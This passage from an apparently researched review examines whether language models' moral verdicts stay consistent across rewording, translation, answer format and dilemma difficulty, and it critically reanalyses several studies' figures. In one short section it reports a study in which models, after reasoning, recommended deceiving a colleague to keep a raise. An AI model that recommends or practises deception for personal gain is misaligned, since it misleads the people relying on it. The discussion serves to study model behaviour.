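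In the neutral retelling, verdicts against only the narrator and verdicts against only the other party both became less common, while "everyone" and "no one" became more common. This fits neither distrust of narrators who speak for themselves, which should have made models clear more narrators in the retelling, nor flattery of the person asking, which should have made them blame more. The new labels could also have caused the shift, since "all parties are at fault" is a milder verdict than "Everyone Sucks Here".

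### Which verdicts flip most

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable in the Reddit study. The researchers report flip rates of 54.0% for "no one at fault", 50.6% for "everyone", 29.8% for the narrator and 8.9% for the other party. These can't be simple averages over all the edits, because the overall flip rate would then be far above the 12.4% they report. They also give a different rate for "no one" elsewhere, 30.2%. The ranking is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

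This ranking would make sense if the blame-sharing verdicts mark close cases. But it could also come from the labels, because "no one" and "everyone" are each a small change away from two other verdicts. For example, "everyone" can change to the narrator alone or the other party alone. Overall, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, while the rest changed only who else was.

For a more direct test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of 200 original posts 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts. Models flipped more on posts where their repeated verdicts varied more. The correlations range from 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract, but from 0.23 (GPT-4.1) to 0.49 (DeepSeek) in the results section, where the calculation leaves out the run used to identify flips.

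The predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. This seems to support the tie explanation, in which rewording mainly changes the answers of undecided respondents, although undecided models also flip when the wording stays the same.

An entropy of 0.4 corresponds roughly to a ten-to-five split between two verdicts, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree 44% of the time, about as often as the model flipped after rewording. At an entropy of 0.05, the model gives one verdict about 98% of the time, so two runs would disagree about 3% of the time. Rewording therefore added some 12 to 22 percentage points of disagreement where the model was nearly certain, and possibly none where it was undecided.

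When a model is almost evenly split between answers, the number of extra flips can understate a moderate shift, so undecided models may still have been more susceptible. But the correlation doesn't show that they were, because ordinary random variation could also produce it.

A separate language model marked where the reasoning models checked or reconsidered a conclusion in their written reasoning. In scenarios where they did this under all three structured protocols, their verdicts agreed across protocols 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they never did. Their verdicts thus tend to be less stable in dilemmas where they visibly reconsider, as one would expect if those dilemmas were closely balanced.

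### Emphasising one side

Describing an outcome as a gain or a loss doesn't change the facts, but it can suggest which option needs a justification. "Refusing leaves her in pain" makes refusal sound harmful, while "helping spares her pain" makes helping sound kind. A careful respondent could recognize that the two are equivalent and give the same verdict. But a prompt that also argues that one option violates a duty changes more than the framing.

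This problem affects the widely varying contradiction rates that Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report in *Incoherent by Design?*. They tested three small or mid-sized models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts for each of three schools of ethics: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they express.

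In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, although he died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One deontological prompt adds that lying to her violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another adds that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both prompts end with "Is this morally correct?"

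The scenario is the same in both prompts, but the question differs because "this" refers to lying in one and to telling the truth in the other. Someone who firmly supports the lie should answer yes to the first and no to the second. The prompts also stress different duties, and a deontologist may recognise both.

The researchers used Gemini and human annotators to translate the models' answers into formal logic, then looked for conflicts within each pair. For this scenario, they found conflicts in seven of nine pairs across the three models, or 78%, the paper's headline figure. Across all four deontological scenarios, the rate was 25%, and two had no conflicts. In the utilitarian scenarios, the tables show conflicts in 7 of 36 pairs, or 19%.

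Llama's two answers about the mother show that a small difference can count as a conflict. In one answer, the choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Both could be true. The logical translation uses the same symbol for the moral correctness of "the choice" in each answer, and Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that the resulting statements do not completely align, which is a much weaker finding than a contradiction.

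A utilitarian example has a more basic problem, which is that its prompts give different information about the consequences. A public library manager must decide how to share limited funds between busy branches and small ones. In one prompt, funding small rural branches creates benefits that outweigh the convenience of city users. In another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian could accept each claim in turn and reach opposite verdicts.

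The 78% therefore measures how often formal translations of the answers conflict when each prompt emphasizes a different moral point, not how often answers flip across equivalent questions. Some of the conflicts may come from a tendency to echo the prompt's argument or from random variation. Ending every prompt with "Should you lie to her?" would make the verdicts comparable, although the arguments before the question would still differ.

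### Adding context that ought to matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately add information known to affect human judgment. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, expands 302 of the high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

| Version | What it adds or changes |
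| --- | --- |
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' terrified screams |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family |

The researchers asked 22 models for 60 answers per version, averaging over question templates and option orders as in MoralChoice. They then measured the contextual preference shift:

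$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{changed version}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original})$$

Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. On average, the models' answers shifted most when the prompt stressed consequences. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the relationship version had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and consequences (8.3).

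Changing a verdict seems reasonable in the consequences version, because preventing further crimes is another reason to kill the leader. A model that ignored this reason would be consistent but would overlook a relevant fact. Whether the verdict should change in the relationship version depends on a disputed question in ethics. Someone who thinks every life deserves equal weight should judge both cases alike, while someone who believes in special duties to family may judge them differently.

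The screams are the hardest to classify. Anyone could already infer that kidnapped hostages are frightened, so the recording adds vividness more than information. People's judgments shift too, but that doesn't justify the shift, because framing effects in people may be mistakes.

These results don't by themselves show that the models responded to the moral content. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes for comparison. The consequences version is about ten words longer than the original on average, and the extra words might make answers more random. Because 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rules, more randomness would also make most of them break rules more often.

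If answers were drifting towards chance, the strictest models should have shifted most. But the shift was about the same size wherever a model started, which is evidence against this explanation.

The researchers also interpret flips using boundary mass, the share of scenarios in which a model's original probability of breaking the rule is close to 50%. Suppose context raises that probability from 48% to 55% in one scenario and from 10% to 30% in another. Only the first verdict flips, although the second shift is almost three times as large. A high flip rate and a high boundary mass together may therefore reflect many close cases rather than strong reactions to context.

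Some additions concern the narrator's attitude rather than the events. In the Reddit study, six kinds of persuasive addition flipped 10.8% of verdicts on average. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 4.3 points. This shift may be reasonable, since other people's opinions can be evidence.

Adding a claim of innocence also raised blame, by 1.9 points. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The new ending can't change whether questioning her was wrong at the time, but it might change how much blame the narrator deserves now if blame depends partly on willingness to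 admit fault.

Sauter and Schirmer describe three policies for such cases: refuse to judge dilemmas, apply rules rigidly, or weigh context as people do. A low flip rate is desirable under the second policy but could be a defect under the third.

### Checking that two versions are equivalent

Researchers often ask people to compare the versions, but even careful readers may disagree about which changes count. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 rewrites, and both judged that every rewrite preserved the core conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8. They agreed on 75 of the 100, so they must have flagged only one rewrite in common, out of 26 flagged in total. This agreement was no better than chance.

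Automatic checks take less work than manual ones but miss different problems. Sauter and Schirmer edited some scenarios to make them more neutral, then used a language model to turn each text into a vector. Edited scenarios had an average similarity of 0.90 to their originals, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. This shows that the topic stayed the same, but the moral question could still have changed. For example, replacing "a stranger" with "your brother" can change the moral question while leaving most of the story intact.

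A stricter test uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Two versions count as equivalent only if each follows from the other. "She begs for help" implies that she asks for help, but asking doesn't imply begging, so the pair should fail. The model can make mistakes, especially with long stories, and logically equivalent versions can still differ in emphasis.

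Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then back. Researchers can use it to produce paraphrases or to look for meanings that are lost in the process. But if "begs" comes back as "asks", the fault may lie in the translation rather than in the original rewrite.

Errors in these checks can inflate measured inconsistency. If a share $e$ of the rewrites changes the moral question, the measured flip rate is

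$$F = (1-e)f + eg$$

where $f$ is the flip rate for sound rewrites and $g$ is the rate for faulty ones. Suppose that 10% of rewrites are faulty, and that models flip on 3% of the sound ones and 50% of the faulty ones. The measured rate is 7.7%, and nearly two-thirds of the flips come from faulty rewrites. An error rate that seems tolerable for the dataset can therefore account for most of the result.

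Misreading the answers has a similar effect. If a program sorts answers into two verdicts and gets each answer wrong 10% of the time, independently, it will record two answers with the same verdict as different 18% of the time. This matters most for free-form answers, where a program must decide what the model concluded.

A strict filter that accepts only nearly identical sentences will remove faulty rewrites, but it will also remove sound ones that use very different words, so it may make a model look more consistent than it is. Reviewers should judge the pairs before they see the model's verdicts. If they examine only the pairs where the verdict flipped and discard the faulty ones, faulty pairs that did not flip will stay in the sample and make the flip rate too low.

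## What do translations and answer formats reveal?

Translating a dilemma changes its words but should leave the moral question the same. Suppose a model advises the child to refuse when the mother's story is in English but to assist when it is in Hindi. At least four things could explain the reversal.

The translation may be wrong, for example if "help her die" comes out as "let her die". The model may have learned from much less Hindi text than English, and so misread the story or fall back on a habit such as picking the first option. Braun's results from legal questions in English, German and Polish suggest that such habits can differ between languages. The model may also understand both versions but have absorbed different moral views from English and Hindi writing about dying parents. Or it may be undecided in both languages, so that almost any change could reverse its answer.

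### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 short dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. Presenting each dilemma in both option orders produced 98,440 prompts. Each prompt ended with the start of a sentence about whom the car should save, which discouraged the 19 models from refusing to choose.

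For each language, the researchers calculated how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the elderly, the fit over the unfit, and high-status people over low-status people. They then measured how much these six percentages varied across languages, and found standard deviations from 14.7 to 24.7, depending on the model. The formula as printed adds up the variation in all six preferences. If the researchers used it that way, a typical single preference varied by about 6 to 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, always spared humans over pets in most languages, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino.

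As with the totals in the abortion survey, these averages can hide flips that cancel each other out.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether models did worse in less widely spoken languages. For most models, the number of speakers had no significant relation to how closely the model's preferences matched human ones. I don't think this rules out weaker ability in those languages, because the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text and matching human averages doesn't test understanding well. A model that guessed would score near 50% on every preference, which may be closer to people's mixed answers than a firm preference is. GPT-4o mini matched people worst of all 19 models, largely because its preferences were nearly all-or-nothing.

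Any comparison between languages also needs a baseline within each language. The researchers tested two Llama 3 models on five paraphrases in each of 14 languages. Two paraphrases in the same language got the same answer 81% of the time, so rewording alone changed about one answer in five.

### Firm but opposite answers

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B four dilemmas in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The models could answer that the person should act, that the person should not act, or "can't decide". The researchers ran each of the six option orders five times, which produced 30 answers per dilemma in each language.

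On a dilemma about a man called Rajesh, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 30 times in English. In most of the other languages, it usually gave the opposite answer. Its answers were also unanimous in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, but mixed in Hindi, Russian and Swahili. If "most" means at least four of the six, GPT-4 must have given the opposite answer every time in at least one language. An undecided model would probably have given mixed answers when the option order changed, so a translation error or a different moral view is a better explanation.

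The researchers then added a policy to the prompt, such as putting loyalty to a friend before professional impartiality, and told the model to decide strictly by it. Every policy had an opposite, so a model that ignored the policies and always gave the same verdict would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time in English, 88% in Spanish and 87% in Russian, but only 72% in Swahili, 70% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi.

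Following a stated policy doesn't require a moral view, so these gaps suggest weaker ability, although a model with a strong view might also resist the policy. When asked whether Heinz should steal a drug, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time in every language except Hindi, where it gave its most common answer only half the time. Because GPT-4 also had trouble following policies in Hindi, misreading is at least as likely an explanation as indecision. Agarwal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the differences between languages reflect culture or poor performance.

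### Do models learn local moral views?

If models absorbed a separate moral view from each language, their answers in each language should agree with its speakers' judgments. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. One of its datasets contains judgments collected separately from speakers of six languages, so translation errors cannot explain the results. The researchers measured agreement with the local majority by weighted F1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

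| Language | Agreement with local judgments |
| --- | --- |
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that the models mostly apply shared moral ideas rather than local ones. Weaker ability probably contributes too. If two answers are equally common, guessing at random gives a score of about 0.5, while always choosing the same answer gives 0.33. The Hindi score could therefore come partly from a habit of choosing one answer or from invalid replies. The local dilemmas may also have been harder in some languages than in others.

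The researchers also traced phrases in one model's answers to its public training data. About 97% of the web documents that matched its English answers were in English, and 89% of those that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese. A model could therefore learn different moral views from text in different languages, though the researchers caution that a matching phrase does not show that a document caused a judgment.

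### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model that reads a dilemma in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the input and reasoning languages independently. They had nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judge 847 disputes from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. They presented each case in English and in Chinese and prompted the models to reason in either language, which gave four combinations.

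On the Reddit disputes, changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

Yet on the Reddit disputes the two changes caused about the same number of flips. The likely explanation is that flips caused by the story's language go in both directions and largely cancel out, while those caused by the reasoning language more often go the same way. Claude Sonnet 4's highest flip rate was 19%, even though neither change moved its overall severity by more than 3 points.

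A shift in one direction suggests that the model has become harsher or more lenient. Li and colleagues found that most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, while the relative importance of different moral considerations hardly changed. Flips that cancel out are more plausibly a sign of indecision, because a model that finds two answers almost equally good could choose either. But small translation quirks could also push different stories in different directions. The researchers ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero, so they can't compare the flip rates with how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

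Another of their results is stronger evidence that some cases are close. Among the Reddit disputes where the all-English and all-Chinese versions gave different verdicts, changing either the language of the story or the language of the reasoning alone was enough to flip the verdict in half. If the verdicts in the two mixed versions had been independent coin tosses, this would have happened in only a quarter of the disputes. Some disputes therefore seem to lie so near the line between blaming and excusing the narrator that a small change can flip the verdict. Translation errors cannot fully explain this, because changing the language of the reasoning does not change the story.

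But the reasoning effect could have other causes. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, and the prompt told the model to be a native speaker of the language, which could have led it to play a character. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

### Controls that would isolate indecision

The four explanations predict different results in three further tests.

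| Cause | Factual questions about the story | A second, independent translation | Repeated answers in each language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation error | Answers fit the translation but not the original | The original verdict should return | Firm |
| Weaker ability | Frequent errors | Little change | Erratic, or fixed on one position |
| Different moral views | Correct | Little change | Firm in both, but opposed |
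| Indecision | Correct | Could change either way | Close to an even split in both |

Researchers already use some of these controls. Agarwal and colleagues translated their dilemmas back into English and inspected the results. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with Google Translate and again found that the reasoning language had about twice the effect of the story language. Factual questions, such as who asked whom for help in the story about the mother, would also check comprehension. But a model can understand the plot and still have trouble applying a principle in Hindi, so stated policies are a stricter test of ability.

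Repeated answers matter most for telling indecision apart from moral views that differ by language. Suppose one model refuses to assist 95% of the time in English and 5% in Hindi, while another refuses 55% of the time in English and 45% in Hindi. If each model answers once per language, the first gives different answers in the two languages 91% of the time and the second 51%. The model with a firm view in each language therefore has the higher flip rate.

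### What each format asks

A model's verdict can also change with the answer format within a single language. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit disputes, the three structured protocols agreed on only about two-thirds of verdicts. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because formats differ in what they let a respondent report.

| Format | Example | What the answer shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
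| Forced choice | Refuse or assist? | Which of two options the respondent picks |
| Single statement | "The child may assist." Agree or disagree? | Whether one option is acceptable |
| Rating | How wrong is assisting, from 0 to 100? | How strong the objection is |
| Ranking | Order these: refuse, assist, ask for better pain relief | Which options are better, but not which are acceptable |
| Free text | What should the child do? | A verdict with reasons and conditions, which someone must then interpret |

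A respondent might think that assisting is acceptable, refusing is better, and asking for better pain relief is best. They would then agree with the single statement, choose "refuse" in the forced choice and rank pain relief first, without contradicting themselves.

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) compared several of these formats using 1,079 dilemmas written by GPT-4o. Each dilemma offers six actions, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment. The concerns are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty and sanctity (purity and the protection of sacred things). In one dilemma, a manager finds a security flaw in a software product. The care action is to warn all affected users, while the sanctity action is to halt other projects and cleanse the software. Models judged each action alone, then chose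 among two, three or all six, with the options in random order.

These are GPT-4o's results:

| Concern | Accepted alone | Chosen among six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 91% | 29% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% |

Jotautaitė and colleagues describe such gaps as inconsistency. But GPT-4o accepted an average of 4.4 of the six actions per dilemma when it judged each one separately, and it could choose only one when it was shown all six together. The manager could reasonably approve of both cleansing the software and warning users, then choose the warning when allowed only one action.

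Even the change in ranking can be consistent. GPT-4o accepted the sanctity action 83% of the time and the fairness action 68% of the time, yet it preferred the fairness action in 62% of direct comparisons. If it accepts every action that is good enough, the sanctity action must be better in at least 15% of dilemmas to produce the 15-point gap. GPT-4o preferred the sanctity action in 38% of the comparisons, so the two results are compatible.

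The detailed results do contain an inconsistency that is harder to dismiss. When GPT-4o chose between care and loyalty, it picked loyalty 13% of the time. When a third action was available, it picked loyalty 23 to 27% of the time. Adding an option shouldn't make loyalty a more frequent choice, because if loyalty is the best of three actions, it is also better than care. Even a model that drew a different moral ranking for each answer would follow this rule. GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 also broke it.

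One possible cause is that the model sometimes picked a fixed position. With three options in random order, this would move each action's share towards one-third. But GPT-4o chose loyalty only 4% of the time among six options, so the position bias would have to be stronger with three options than with six.

### How forced choice can create flips

Many models don't take a side when the answer format allows it. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about political and social values. Its four answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

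Without an instruction to pick an option, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one 76% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, but 63 presented arguments for both sides and only 6 were outright refusals.

The researchers then pressured the models to choose. One version of the prompt said the user would lose their job unless the model picked an option. A late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, which had given a valid answer to one of the 62 propositions without pressure, answered nearly every time with it. But across ten slightly different wordings of the opening question, it contradicted itself on 23 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Mistral 7B, the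 most compliant model without pressure, contradicted itself on 14.

Removing "it depends" as an option can produce such contradictions. Suppose a model facing the mother's dilemma answers "it depends" 80% of the time, "refuse" 12% and "assist" 8%. If we ask it twice, its answers will be directly opposed only about 2% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.08). If we remove "it depends" and the other two answers keep their proportions, the model refuses 60% of the time and assists 40%, so its two answers will be opposed 48% of the time.

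Forced choice may have exposed the model's indecision here, but the answer "it depends" had already expressed it more directly. That answer may also have meant that the right choice depends on facts missing from the story, such as whether the mother has refused treatment. A respondent with a firm rule for each possible set of facts has no moral uncertainty, but a forced choice makes them guess the facts.

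Allowing abstention doesn't remove all inconsistency. GPT-4 could answer "can't decide" about Rajesh, yet it gave firm and opposite verdicts in different languages. Abstentions also don't always express doubt. When choosing among the six actions in Jotautaitė and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude 2 failed to pick a single one 24% of the time, while Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 almost always picked one. This difference could come from changes in safety training rather than in how undecided the models were.

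Leaving out abstentions, like leaving out invalid answers in MoralChoice, can make a model look more consistent than it is. Researchers should report how often the model abstained and whether it abstained on the same dilemmas under every wording.

### Controversial topics

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that models' answers were more stable. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all four measures, and about as consistent as people on paraphrases and related questions. Most were somewhat less consistent when they answered in free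 text.

Consistency also depended on the topic. Llama 3 70B had an inconsistency of about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum of 0.46 for two-sided questions, and 0 on women's rights. Before it was trained as a chat model, it scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights. Across related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent.

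A tendency to say "yes" could explain part of this gap. For the American topics in English, "yes" expressed support in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. If every topic had the average mix of questions, a model that had no views and always said "yes" would contradict itself in 11% of pairs of answers on an uncontroversial topic and 46% on a controversial one.

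Paraphrases avoid this problem because "yes" means the same thing in each version. Moore and colleagues found that chat models were also more consistent across paraphrases of uncontroversial questions than controversial ones, which is better evidence that the topic itself affects consistency.

### Verdicts and ratings

A small change in a model's rating can flip its verdict. Suppose a model rates how wrong it would be for the child to assist, from 0 to 100, and judges the act wrong if the rating is above 50. If it rates the act 52 under one wording and 48 under another, its verdict flips.

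The line between "wrong" and "not wrong" doesn't have to be at the midpoint of the rating scale. Someone might call an act wrong only if they rate it above 60, and so answer "not wrong" while giving it a 55. A respondent with a fixed line would contradict themselves if they gave a higher rating to an act they called not wrong than to one they called wrong. Researchers can look for such contradictions by collecting both ratings and verdicts on many dilemmas.

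A rating near the midpoint doesn't necessarily express doubt either. A model that rates assisting at 50 every time may be consistently rating it as moderately wrong. Another model might also average 50 by rating it at 10 half the time and 90 the other half, but its answers swing between treating the act as nearly harmless and treating it as a grave wrong.

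## Are models less consistent where the moral question is harder?

If models flip their answers because they are undecided, they should flip more often on close calls than on easy questions. Testing this requires a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on the flips, or the argument becomes circular. Moral dilemmas have no answer key to show which ones are hard, so researchers use annotators' labels, the split of human opinion, the spread of a model's answers to a repeated prompt, or the model's expressed confidence.

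### Close for whom?

MoralChoice sorts dilemmas by how hard they look to people. It classes the mother's request to die as ambiguous, yet four leading models of 2023 each favoured refusing at least 75% of the time. In one scenario that annotators found clear-cut, a basketball player can pretend to be fouled to win a free throw, and at least seven of the 28 models that Scherrer and colleagues tested strongly favoured pretending.

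The ambiguous scenarios also have longer descriptions of the situation, averaging 36 words compared with 15 for the clear-cut ones, so a difference in flips could come from the extra text.

How evenly people split on a moral question gives a finer scale of difficulty than a label does. But an even split shows only that people disagree, not that any of them are unsure, because it can come from two confident camps, as it often does on abortion.

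Repeating the prompt measures how close the question is for the model itself, and is probably the best of the four measures. It fails when a model always picks the first option, because the model then gives the same answer on every run and looks certain even if it has no view. Random variation in answers also increases both disagreement between runs and flips, so the two are linked by construction.

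Expressed confidence is a less reliable measure of doubt. In the study of Reddit disputes, van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" in the models' explanations. Retelling a post in the third person flipped more verdicts than any other edit to the story. Expressed confidence should have fallen if it tracked the models' doubt, but it rose slightly, by the equivalent of one extra confident word in about 1,200.

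The probability a model gives its final answer can also mislead. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the narrator a raise. After reasoning about such cases, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave its chosen option a probability above 90%. But when models reasoned again from the start, many recommendations to deceive changed to recommendations to be honest. A model's written reasoning may already have settled its answer, so the final probability doesn't show how another run would end.

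### Two scores that can disagree about the same model

MoralChoice found that models were about equally inconsistent in clear-cut and ambiguous scenarios, whereas the Reddit study found that verdict changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. The results differ partly because the studies measured inconsistency differently. MoralChoice's QF-C score compares whole answer distributions, so with enough samples, random variation among answers to the same question form does not count as inconsistency. The Reddit study compared single verdicts, which can also differ by chance.

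The earlier formula for lean and push shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a lean of 3 on a clear-cut dilemma and no lean on a close one. The table gives its scores on each dilemma with no push, a mild push or a strong push towards the first option.

| Push | Inconsistency (1 − QF-C), clear-cut | Inconsistency, close | Flip rate, clear-cut | Flip rate, close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
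| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 10% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 73% | 96% |

With no push from the order of the options, the flip rate still rises from 9% to 50% because the model is equally likely to choose either option in the close dilemma. With a mild push, the flip rate also rises about fivefold, but the inconsistency score rises too little for MoralChoice's small samples to detect. Both findings could therefore be true of the same models, and neither would show that wording matters more in close cases.

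The model in the last row has a strong habit. It flips on most clear-cut dilemmas too, so a flip is weak evidence that a dilemma was close.

### Newer models on the same scenarios

The age and size of the models could also explain the clash, since those in MoralChoice date from 2023 or earlier and many were small. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports flip rates on the same scenarios for Gemma 4 4B, a small open model from 2026. Before the training that the paper tests, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of the model's verdicts on the ambiguous scenarios and 1.2% on the clear-cut ones.

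The tie explanation predicts that twelvefold difference, but a model's age does not fully explain the pattern. Among the older small models in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 tests, Mistral 7B also flipped mostly on the ambiguous scenarios, whereas Gemma 2B flipped often on both sets. This difference fits the table above, where the push is mild for Mistral and strong for Gemma 2B.

Gemma 4's flip rates include random variation, because the researchers sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7. A model that was unaffected by option order and gave its favoured verdict 92% of the time would also flip on about 14% of dilemmas. So the difference between the two sets is good evidence that the ambiguous scenarios were closer calls for Gemma 4, but weaker evidence that option order affected its verdicts more in those scenarios.

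The difference also depends on what else is in the prompt. The researchers put four randomly chosen worked examples before each dilemma, from clear-cut scenarios they had set aside. The flip rate fell to 4.3% on the ambiguous scenarios and rose to 4.4% on the clear-cut ones, so the two rates were nearly equal.

The examples seem to have changed how the model expressed doubt. With them, it recognised ambiguity in 30.3% of the ambiguous scenarios, up from 16.0%. It also called 103 of the 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. Perhaps the model now stated some of the indecision it had previously shown by flipping. Whatever the reason, adding four irrelevant examples removed the link between flips and ambiguity, even though the dilemmas were the same.

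### Flips when people barely have a preference

The same paper also tests closeness on a continuous scale, using arguments instead of dilemmas. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of arguments, each pair on a single topic, from a collection in which crowd workers had rated each argument's quality. The gap between the two ratings, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly people preferred one argument. Two sizes of Gemma 4, 4B and 31B, judged which argument in each pair was better, once in each order.

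| | 31B judge | 4B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips where human preference was weakest | 16.6% | 35.1% |
| Flips where it was strongest | 2.6% | 22.7% |
| Agreement with people on pairs judged the same way in both orders, weakest preference | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| The same, strongest preference | 95.0% | 93.3% |

The 31B judge flipped 6.4 times as often on the closest pairs as on the clearest ones, while the 4B judge flipped only 1.5 times as often. These measured ratios determine how strongly a flip indicates that a pair is close. If a pair is equally likely to come from either group, a flip by the 31B judge raises the chance that it is a close one from 50% to 86%, and a flip by the 4B judge raises it only to 61%.

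The two judges look more alike in percentage points. As human preference for one argument grew stronger, the flip rate fell by 14.0 points for the large judge and 12.4 for the small one. Closeness between the arguments therefore seems to raise both flip rates by a similar amount, and the small judge's rate is about 20 points higher at every level of preference. The small judge still flips in 22.7% of cases where people clearly prefer one argument, and those flips can't be due to people finding the arguments close.

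The researchers attribute this remainder to limited capacity. The small judge may detect which argument is better but still follow the order, or it may be unable to distinguish the arguments in some pairs that people find easy. Its 93.3% agreement with people doesn't show which explanation is right, because that figure excludes the pairs on which it flipped. Some flips will also be due to chance, since each judge gave one sampled answer per order.

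The large judge has the opposite mismatch. It seems to have had settled preferences between arguments that people rated as nearly equal. It chose the same argument in both orders for about 83% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random, but those consistent choices matched people's only 57.1% of the time.

The judges also differed in which aspect of an argument was hardest for them to compare. The small judge flipped or declared a tie most often on logic and least often on rhetoric, and the large judge did the reverse.

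Both judges could answer "tie", but were instructed to do so only when a pair was truly equal. The large judge answered "tie" on 0.4% of pairs and the small one on 3.6%. The researchers conclude that indecision shows up almost entirely as flips. That is plausible for the large judge, but it would mean the small one was undecided on nearly a quarter of the clearest pairs. It seems at least as likely that the small judge tends to follow the order.

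All of this concerns argument quality. A judge can often see that one argument is clearer or better supported without deciding whether its conclusion is right. A model's verdict on the mother's request may depend more on defaults from safety training, which could keep its answers consistent however hard the question is.

### Making a question harder by degrees

Different dilemmas may also differ in ways other than how close the choice is, so a cleaner method is to take one question and make it gradually harder. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) did this with reading-comprehension questions in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They asked models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, then gradually reduced how much of the relevant text the models saw and how closely the answers related to the question. The order of the answers had almost no effect on the models'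 choices when the correct answer was clear, but its effect grew steeply as the choice became doubtful.

This is good evidence that a lack of grounds for choosing can make a model pick an option by its position. But the grounds are lacking here because information is missing. A model deciding whether the child should help her mother die may have all the facts and good reasons on both sides, and it could react differently to balanced reasons than to having none.

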